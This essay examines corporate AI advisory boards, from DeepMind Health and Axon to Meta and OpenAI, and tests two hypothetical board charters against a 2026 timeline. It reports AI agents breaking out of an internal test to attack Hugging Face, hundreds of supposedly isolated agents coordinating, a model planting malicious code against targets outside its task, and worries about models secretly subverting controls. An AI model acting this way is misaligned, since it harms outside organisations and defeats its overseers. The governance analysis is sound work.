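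In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) followed up on its first-year recommendations, which makes its influence unusually easy to check. The panel had asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind had since put its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil on its website. DeepMind had also set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers after the panel complained about its lack of public engagement. The panel had also asked for a clearer public explanation of the division's relationship with Google, but a year later it found that explanation still conspicuously absent.

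Good access did not guarantee that every reviewer understood the technology. After the panel's 2017 briefing, a DeepMind representative contacted Quartz to say that one reviewer, Eileen Burbidge, might have been "misspeaking" and that Streams used no AI. The panel's written report was correct on this point, so the mistake was probably a slip. Still, nine busy people with other jobs can't follow a technical company closely without staff.

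In 2018 the panel and DeepMind agreed on more regular terms. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, since unpaid work favoured people whose employers could spare them. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but a DeepMind executive would have the final say. The panel would also give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. The notice period seems fair because it lets a company correct errors but not block publication. The final say over members is a bigger concession, although DeepMind had chosen all the original members.

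On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, which would help the app reach patients around the world. Research Professional News reported that the move also ended DeepMind's review panel. Three of the reviewers had joined only a few months earlier. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said it ended the panel because it was too focused on the UK. That is a better reason to add reviewers from other countries than to stop reviewing the British hospitals that were still using the app.

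Huppert found that the lack of a confidentiality agreement limited what the reviewers could learn. They had a right to know what happened inside DeepMind Health, but nobody could tell them about matters at Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, because those required secrecy. They could have the app's code inspected but may have had no way to learn about a reorganisation that would abolish their panel. He adds that neither of the units that took over the division's work has used an equivalent panel.

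### Nine days at Google

Google's own attempt was much shorter-lived. The company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April. The council was to consider hard questions under Google's published AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) set out plans for four meetings that year and a public report summarising them.

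Google's AI ethics council never met. Within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google's staff had petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Many of the staff found her views on transgender rights and immigration unacceptable. Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

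Bryson (2019), a member of the council, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that its first task would have been to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on facial recognition that Google had written internally. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from members. Google staff had told her they wanted people who knew things the company didn't, who would be blunt, and who would change their minds when they learned something new. They did not intend any member to represent a particular group.

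This was a sensible way to choose a working group, but Google listed the members' credentials in its announcement without explaining why it had picked each of them. Staff and campaigners reasonably saw membership of the council as a sign of the company's approval. The city manager in Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a similar problem in 1976 and wrote to the city council explaining his choices. An explanation might not have saved Google's council, since the protesters objected to James herself, but it would have let people debate Google's reasons for choosing her as well as her reputation.

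Google's closure of the council shows how little a company may lose by closing a board. Google could have replaced one or two members, but no contract or law required it to keep the council, and dropping the whole project ended the argument sooner. The closure is little evidence of how Google would have treated criticism, because the council had not given any advice.

### The ethics board at Axon

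Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and software that police use to store evidence. In 2018 it created a board to advise on the ethics of its AI products. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's purpose is "not to formally approve particular products". The board's eleven members at that time included technologists, lawyers and former police chiefs.

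The board's written operating principles took the form of promises from Axon. The company would discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and would explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. Axon's staff could also take concerns to a board member who acted as an ombudsperson.

Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, although some declined the meeting fee or gave it away. It also paid $20,000 towards staffing the board to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. The centre drafted agendas and helped prepare reports, and its director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later its chair. The board therefore had its own staff, but their work depended partly on Axon's money.

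Members of Axon's advisory board signed limited confidentiality agreements. They could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but had to keep products in development confidential, permanently if Axon dropped them. This protected the company's ideas, but it could hide the board's clearest successes, because members who talked Axon out of a bad product might never be able to say so. In practice, Axon agreed whenever members asked to give reporters information that the agreements might have covered.

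The board was controversial before it had done anything. In April 2018 more than forty civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to its members, arguing that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Axon had invited several campaigners to join, but most refused, some because of the confidentiality agreements. A year later the board had at least one member from an affected community, but its members admitted that it was still not diverse enough. They also printed the critical letter in full in their first report.

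Axon's AI ethics board changed what the company sold. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. Axon later withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists both decisions as examples of the board's influence. The resigning members had little reason to flatter Axon, so the claim is fairly convincing.

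### The vote on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones, according to the Policing Project (2023). The members spent more than a year on it. At that stage Axon proposed a small pilot study in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and started a public report.

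On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would station the drones in schools and other public places and link them to AI-powered surveillance. The board had never considered this use. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, which the operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

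Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. Axon halted its Taser drone project (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had earlier defended the announcement of the drone as a contribution to public debate about school safety.

The dispute seems to have been about more than the drone. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so unless the membership changed in those few weeks, at least one person who had supported it also resigned. The resigning members wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time the company had ignored its promise to consult them and announced a much broader plan than the one they had reviewed.

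Axon mostly kept the promise for four years. In 2019 the members described the company as "fastidious" about the principles and said it had never refused them information. But when Smith saw an urgent reason to break the promise, the members had no practical way to enforce it and could only embarrass the company by leaving.

### Axon after the resignations

Axon's halt was temporary. In April 2023 it wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. It had not sold any Taser drones by then and described the idea as an early concept. A foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the project, but the company opposed the proposal.

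The former members kept working on the subject without Axon. In January 2023 they published a report recommending that any use of such drones require lawmakers' approval and that a human always decide whether to fire. They could probably speak more freely, but they no longer got an early look at the company's plans.

In September 2022 Axon replaced its old board with a weaker one, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which was to advise on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon would not make its members available for interviews. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website. The 2019 report remains available because the Policing Project keeps its own copy, a simple precaution that any company board could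 take.

Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025 the Edmonton Police Service in Canada began a trial with the company, which it announced in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). About 50 officers wore cameras that could recognise roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not see the matches, which staff would analyse later at the station.

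The old board had advised Axon to wait at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for people of different races and genders. Smith says it has become significantly more accurate. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, so by its own account it has not clearly met the second condition. Friedman asked the company to publish its evaluations. If the board had still existed, its members could have asked to see them before the trial began.

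Alberta's privacy commissioner also had little warning, receiving the police's assessment of the privacy risks on the day the police announced the trial. But a privacy regulator, unlike an ethics board, has a legal role whether or not the company wants its opinion. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because ethics can easily lose to commercial interests.

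### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board binding power over a small class of decisions. The board began taking cases in October 2020. When it rules that Meta should restore or remove a particular post, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it can reject the recommendations.

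Meta also gave up some control over the Oversight Board's funding. In 2019 it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays for the board, and in 2022 it announced another $150 million. Meta can't take this money back if it dislikes a ruling. The trustees formally appoint the board's members, and Meta, the trustees and the board must all agree to any change to the charter. However, Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other original members.

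In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension Facebook had imposed on Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but it objected that the company had set no end date. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on two years, so the board had made the company apply a definite rule to a very prominent user.

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but it has much less power over the rules for judging them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that the company had made the changes "hastily" and had not published any prior assessment of their effects on human rights, but it had no power to block them. A company with such a board can therefore comply with every ruling and still change the policy behind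 thousands of similar cases.

The board's subjects have widened somewhat. In January 2026 it took up its first case on a permanent account ban, which affects everything a person might post in future. Its work on AI has mostly concerned what people upload. In 2024, for example, it criticised Meta's rules on manipulated video as too narrow after a case about an altered clip of President Biden. Meta then expanded its labelling of AI-generated material and credited the board's advice, which is reasonable evidence that the board influenced policy. But reviewing an AI-generated post is very different from reviewing whether Meta should release an AI model.

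### OpenAI's advisers and its directors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an advisory council and also a safety committee, which can stop a release. The company announced the council, called the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025. Its eight researchers and clinicians would advise on how chatbots affect people's mental health. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council has no more formal power than the volunteers at Oak Ridge.

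On the day OpenAI announced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic material for age-verified adults. Council members reportedly opposed this "adult mode" when the company discussed it with them in early 2026. OpenAI had already delayed the launch from December 2025 into the new year, and in March it reportedly put the plan on hold indefinitely.

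This looks like a success for the council, but the company had other reasons to wait. It was struggling to tell adults from children reliably, and a mistake could have exposed it to lawsuits. The council's discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered most. If the members had published their objections at the time, they would have a better claim to credit for the delay.

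Unlike an advisory board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman among its members. He left the committee that September, and it became a group of four directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It reviews the safety of major models and can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

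When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had been reviewing the plan. Under these commitments, the committee belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend its meetings. Because two state officials have the commitments in writing, it would be harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly than it was for Axon to ignore a set of operating principles.

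Directors, however, are insiders who share responsibility for the organisation's success, and most of OpenAI's foundation directors also sit on the company's board. The public sees little of the committee's work. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### Who could publish and who controlled the money

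The table compares the six bodies on their power over decisions, if any, and on two protections that are especially important when no open-meetings law applies.

| Body | Could it publish without permission? | Did it have money the company could not withdraw? | Could it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Yes, with five working days' notice for some publications from 2018 | No, the company paid a yearly budget | No |
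| Google's advisory council | Google planned to publish a summary, but the council never met | None announced | No |
| Axon's ethics board | Yes on public products, but not on those in development | No | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes | Yes, whatever Meta has already paid into the trust | On particular posts and accounts, but not on policy |
| OpenAI's expert council | No such right announced | None announced | No |
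| OpenAI's safety committee | No such right announced | Not an outside body, so it has no separate fund | Yes, it can halt a release |

Only Meta's board clearly had both protections. It has also lasted longer than the boards at DeepMind, Google or Axon, which fits the idea that secure funding helps a board survive. But it may also have survived because its binding decisions were easy for Meta to carry out. Restoring a post doesn't waste years of work, as cancelling a product can. The board also still has some reason to care what Meta thinks, because its trust would eventually run out if Meta stopped adding to it.

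The DeepMind Health reviewers had the most freedom to publish, which made their work more useful while they had it. Other companies and hospitals could read the security audit and the legal opinion, whatever DeepMind thought of them. But the right to publish did not help keep the panel in existence. A company could protect a panel fairly cheaply by paying several years' budget into a trust at the start and letting the panel finish its work even if the company reorganises. At £50,000 a year, five years of funding would have cost DeepMind £250,000.

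Publication and secrecy are hard to reconcile. Members of Axon's board saw products early because they had promised not to discuss them, while DeepMind's reviewers could discuss anything but couldn't learn about the parent company's plans. A workable compromise would be for members to keep a product secret until the company launches or abandons it, then publish their advice with any trade secrets removed. The company would keep its head start on competitors, and the public would eventually learn what the board recommended and whether the company followed it.

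## Whether such a board could review frontier AI deployments

An advisory board for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would add to existing reviews. By December 2026, company staff, government institutes and outside researchers were checking some of these models, mostly on terms the companies wrote or agreed to.

### Who checks a frontier model now

The company that builds a model does most of the checking. It tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will handle severe risks. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it had tested two models and judged that neither reached the "High" threshold it had set for AI self-improvement, so it applied the same safeguards as before.

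Frontier safety frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores apply only to the documents, though, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

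California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. But most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so it would be hard to prove that a company had violated those parts of its framework.

Government institutes test some models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK institutes and private evaluators, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. The UK institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model planted malicious code to attack targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated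 runs. The report appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

In September 2026, after incidents that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

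The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal. The table compares three of them, based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
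| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | One report, with nothing on internal-only models. OpenAI may request redactions |

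Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the partners credible and welcomed the programme, but concluded that it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

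The companies also choose their reviewers. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, sets a general expectation of outside review. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. The government does not appoint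 an auditor, and the accord does not prescribe a testing method.

An Illinois law will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. None of these arrangements gives a seat to people whom a model might harm but who have no professional reason to study it.

### Who counts as a neighbour

Most members of the US Department of Energy's (DOE) cleanup boards must live or work in counties near the site, but a frontier model can affect people far from its developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the disclosures that followed included the hacking of an Australian government website. A board recruited from the area around a San Francisco laboratory would not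 have included the people who run that website.

The local community around a data centre may have good questions about noise or demand for power, but it has no better claim than anyone else to advise on what the models inside can do. Customers aren't the right group either, since the victims of a hack may never have used the model that carried it out.

A more promising method is to start from a particular harm and recruit the people who would have to deal with it. For a model that is good at hacking, they might include the people who manage computers at small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. They know things that a company's testers may not, such as how many weeks a hospital needs to install a security fix. Similar knowledge let Denver's residents correct the city's planners. But a board recruited this way would be poorly placed to discuss biological weapons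 or the effects of chatbots on children.

A company could also draw members at random from the public, which would make it harder to pack the board with friends. Members chosen this way would start with little knowledge of the subject, and even the Cambridge board needed about four months to answer one question.

### Releases that outrun the meetings

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A board that met monthly and waited up to 90 days for an answer, as DOE's boards may, could get its answer about a model after the company had replaced it.

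Paid members could meet weekly, but they would then spend most of their time reacting to whatever the company planned to launch next. They would do better to review the rules for releasing models, which change less often than the models do. The Cambridge board similarly advised on a whole class of laboratory and left individual experiments to others. An AI board could ask what a company must show before it sells a model with strong hacking abilities, who gets early access, and how much warning the makers of vulnerable software receive.

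The company would still apply those rules itself on the day of a release, and the hardest cases would be those the rules did not clearly cover. Members would therefore need to review some past releases to check whether the company had done what it said.

Professional evaluators also have trouble keeping up with model launches. Apollo Research will be at OpenAI for four months, and a company that launched a model every month would launch four in that time. Apollo's work and Transluce's both cover how OpenAI trains and tests models in general, which is probably the only sensible use of that much time.

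### Secrets that could help an attacker

Some of the information a reviewer needs would be useful to criminals or competitors. Anthropic cites both risks as reasons for showing material to evaluators without publishing it.

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and a reader of the redacted report can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

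A lay board would normally see the redacted version. It could use the methods already available for secret material, such as cleared members or a closed annex, but the new evaluator agreements contain two simpler options. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A board with both rights could at least tell the public where information had been withheld.

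Companies may resist even this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

However, a company can answer many useful questions without revealing dangerous details. For example, board members can ask how many outside organisations the company's agents have entered without permission, and whether the company told all of them, without learning how any of the attacks worked.

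### What members would need to understand

Even specialists struggle to review a frontier AI company quickly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach and spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or left out important details.

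The tests are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, described the situation as "a mess" and said that results become more variable when researchers move from a single model to several agents working together.

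Volunteers meeting once a month could not check a developer's safety tests, but they could notice what the tests leave out. In its August update, OpenAI said that it tests dangerous abilities with the model reasoning as hard as it can, but tests ordinary safety, including mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use that one. A school nurse on the board might ask, without needing any mathematics, what happens when a distressed teenager uses the highest setting.

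The nurse would then need help to judge a technical reply, as the residents in Providence did. One engineer working for the members would help more than several extra meetings.

### Use inside the company before any release

The year's best-known AI accident, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, happened during a test inside OpenAI. A board whose remit covered only product releases would have had no authority to discuss it.

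Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will always be used this way first, and that companies may choose never to release some of them. A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner get further ahead, which may be worth more than the income from selling it.

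They are most worried about two outcomes, neither of which begins when a model is launched. A model that secretly pursued goals of its own could influence how the company builds later models, and the company's researchers might not notice. Or a company could use its private systems to gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside knew about it.

The board's charter could refer to any use of a model, including by the company's own staff and in tests, rather than to "deployment". Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use, but a board should not have to rely on such a reading. Board members at Los Alamos still can't be sure whether "waste management" includes new waste from weapons production,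 and an AI company's lawyers could argue about "deployment" for just as long.

A slow board would be better suited to reviewing the internal use of AI systems than their release. A company may use a system internally for months, so members who meet monthly could ask which employees may use it, what it can do without a person's approval, and who would notice if it went wrong.

### Two designs

Stix and colleagues recommend two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. Together they would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions on internal use and to enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on who may use a system. Companies would also write a description of each advanced system before using it internally and share the description with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

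The proposed overseeing board would have much more authority than an advisory board. But its experts would supervise with limited disclosure, and the public would still depend on the company and the government to say whether it was working. An advisory board could play a smaller role alongside it, reviewing the rules on access and publishing its opinion of them. Stix and several of her co-authors work at Apollo Research, whose team at OpenAI is now looking for signs that models have tried to subvert controls during internal use.

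*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) starts from the fact that several such boards had already failed. It sets out options for five design questions: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs.

The boards at hazardous sites suggest some answers for an advisory board at an AI company:

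- **Responsibilities.** It should review the rules for release and internal use, along with serious incidents, and leave individual technical tests to evaluators.
- **Legal structure.** It should be a separate body with several years of money in trust, which DeepMind Health's panel lacked.
- **Members.** Associations of hospitals, software maintainers and similar groups should nominate most of them, so that the company can't choose only people it likes.
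- **Decisions.** It should vote and publish dissents. The Hanford board's insistence on consensus left it silent on grout.
- **Resources.** It should have at least one technical adviser whom the members hire and can dismiss.

A company could accept the advice on voting and give up almost nothing. It would be most likely to refuse the advice on money and nominations, since both would make an unwelcome board harder to remove.

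### Public reasons, cover or a narrower job

Supporters of a limited board can argue that it would obtain public reasons for deployment decisions, which is not an auditor's job. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. An assessor can report whether the evidence supports a claim that the company's monitors would catch a misbehaving model. But whether to release the model now or wait until hospitals have fixed their systems is a question about who should bear a risk, which technical skill can help answer but can't settle.

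Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's directors, which must ensure that any problems are fixed. At an open meeting of an advisory board, an executive would have to explain the decision to outsiders, who could ask follow-up questions. The record of the meeting might also be useful in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A court hearing such a case could compare the reasons executives gave a board with what they knew at the time.

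A company that expects lawsuits will ask its lawyers to prepare its answers to the board, so the reasons it gives would be careful and probably rather thin. Companies already publish long accounts of their decisions, so a board's value depends on whether its members can get answers that go beyond the prepared text.

The opposing view is that a board would only lend legitimacy to decisions that a regulator ought to make. OpenAI has refused employee-level access to professional evaluators with strong reputations, and would hardly offer more to a nurse and a hospital manager. It could also tell legislators that the public already had a say. According to NPR, the White House accord was itself a sign that there would be no government regulation for now, so it is reasonable to worry that voluntary measures will take the place of law. Even at Prince William Sound, the better tugs came in large part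 through the state's authority.

Nobody has shown that advisory boards delay regulation, and one in Cambridge led to it. The argument for regulators is still strong where a release could do widespread harm. Third parties who never agreed to the risk need someone who can block the release, and a board whose advice the company may reject can't protect them. A charter could make it harder for the company to use the board as cover by forbidding it to claim the board's approval, though the company would still get some credit for having a board.

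A third position is that these boards suit narrow questions, such as how one public service uses AI. Suppose a county wants a model to sort applications for disability benefits. The affected community is easy to identify, since it is the applicants, their families and the staff who handle the claims. The county can keep the same version of the model for a year while board members study it. Few of the relevant facts are dangerous to publish, and people who have applied for benefits know a great deal about how applications go wrong.

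The county would also be a customer, with no model of its own to defend. It could refer difficult questions to someone else, as the Cambridge city council did, and it could refuse to buy. DeepMind Health's reviewers were most useful at this scale, when they examined one app in a few hospitals and published their findings.

Most of the difficulties of transfer are smaller in such a case, which makes this the best supported of the three positions. But the county's board would need a contract requiring the supplier to announce changes to the model, or members might spend a year reviewing a version no longer in use. The board would also do nothing about the model's other uses; a well-run benefits board in Ohio, for example, would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

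### A hypothetical board in the summer of 2026

The events at OpenAI between July and September 2026 provide a real timetable on which to try out two charters. The exercise is hypothetical, since OpenAI had no such board and nobody can know what the company would have told one.

Suppose the board met on the second Wednesday of each month, as Oak Ridge's did in March and May. It would have met on 8 July, 12 August and 9 September. Under the terms of the US cleanup charter, the company decides what to ask about, and here it has asked for advice on releasing new models. It approves every meeting and has no duty to report incidents. It aims to reply within 90 days, which is DOE's target.

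Under stronger terms, the company tells members about a serious incident within two days of discovering it. The members choose their own subjects and can call a meeting at any time. The company must answer their advice in writing, with reasons, within 14 days.

The July dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters reported the August warning in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the pauses in training and the model's final risk rating. AFP reported the launch in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

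| Date | What happened | Board on cleanup terms | Board on stronger terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Knows nothing | Knows nothing, because OpenAI has not traced the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Reads the news | Reads the news |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | Has no right to be told | Hears by 22 July and can ask whether similar tests are still running |
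| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, and paused some internal work on it | Can advise on the release on 12 August. Reply due by 10 November | Can give the same advice on 12 August. Reply due by 26 August |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | Can't discuss training, which is outside the request | Can ask what must change before training resumes |
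| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack | Reads the reports | Can compare the reports with what OpenAI told it in July |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the largest run | Learns of it afterwards | May still be waiting for an answer about training |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for hacking and limited its full abilities to a small group of testers | Reads the announcement | Can publish its view of the limits |
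| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing Astra | Next meets six days later | Has its advice and the reply on record, but can't stop the release |

Under the terms of DOE's cleanup boards, the board would have met once between the attack and the launch. If it had agreed on advice that evening, the company could have replied as late as 68 days after the release began and still met DOE's deadline. Even if the company had taken only 47 days, as DOE did with Oak Ridge's seven requests, its letter would have arrived on 28 September. Unless an official had chosen to tell them more, the members would have known only as much as an attentive newspaper reader.

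The stronger charter would have made the biggest difference in late July. Members who heard by 22 July could have met the following week and asked whether agents in other tests could reach the internet, whether OpenAI had told Hugging Face everything it knew, and who had the authority to switch the agents off. Advice sent on 27 July would have needed an answer by 10 August, more than two weeks before the public reports.

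OpenAI might fairly have objected to this, because on 20 July it was still trying to contain the agents, and a leak from a board of twenty people could have helped someone exploit the same weakness. A short notice could have avoided most of that risk by saying only that an incident had occurred, that it affected another organisation and that details would follow once the company had contained it. Members would then have had to keep quiet for a while about something their employers might have wanted to know. A hospital manager who learned of a weakness in software that the hospital used would have found this very uncomfortable.

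The 12 August meeting is the best test of the board's influence. Members could have advised OpenAI to withhold Astra's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers, and the company did roughly that in September. But OpenAI had already tightened its internal controls by 7 August and may have been planning the limits too, so the board, had it existed, might now be claiming credit for a decision it had not influenced. OpenAI could well have replied, as DOE did about the Oak Ridge landfill, that existing plans already covered the point. The board would have learned more by asking for something the company was less likely to have planned, such as a month's warning for hospitals and software maintainers before any release. If OpenAI had refused and given reasons, those groups would at least have known by 26 August that they had to prepare by themselves.

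A deadline for replies would not have been enough for the decision about training. Even if members had sent a question on 19 August, the day after the announcement, OpenAI could have waited until 2 September to answer, five days after it restarted the run. For decisions made this quickly, a charter would need to require the company to answer before it acts or explain publicly why it couldn't wait.

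The reports of 26 August would have given both boards much to discuss. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and how about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Members on stronger terms could have called a meeting before the launch and asked whether six days on site had been enough to find the causes. The board on cleanup terms could have requested a meeting but would have needed the company's approval to hold it.

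Neither charter would have given members the British institute's finding about attacks on targets outside the model's task. The 29.2 percent figure does not describe what customers received, because OpenAI had switched its safeguards on for the public. But staff may run a model internally without those safeguards, so the members would have had good reason to ask about the figure before 3 September. For them to do so, the charter would have needed one more clause, entitling the board to a summary of any government test results the company had received before a launch.
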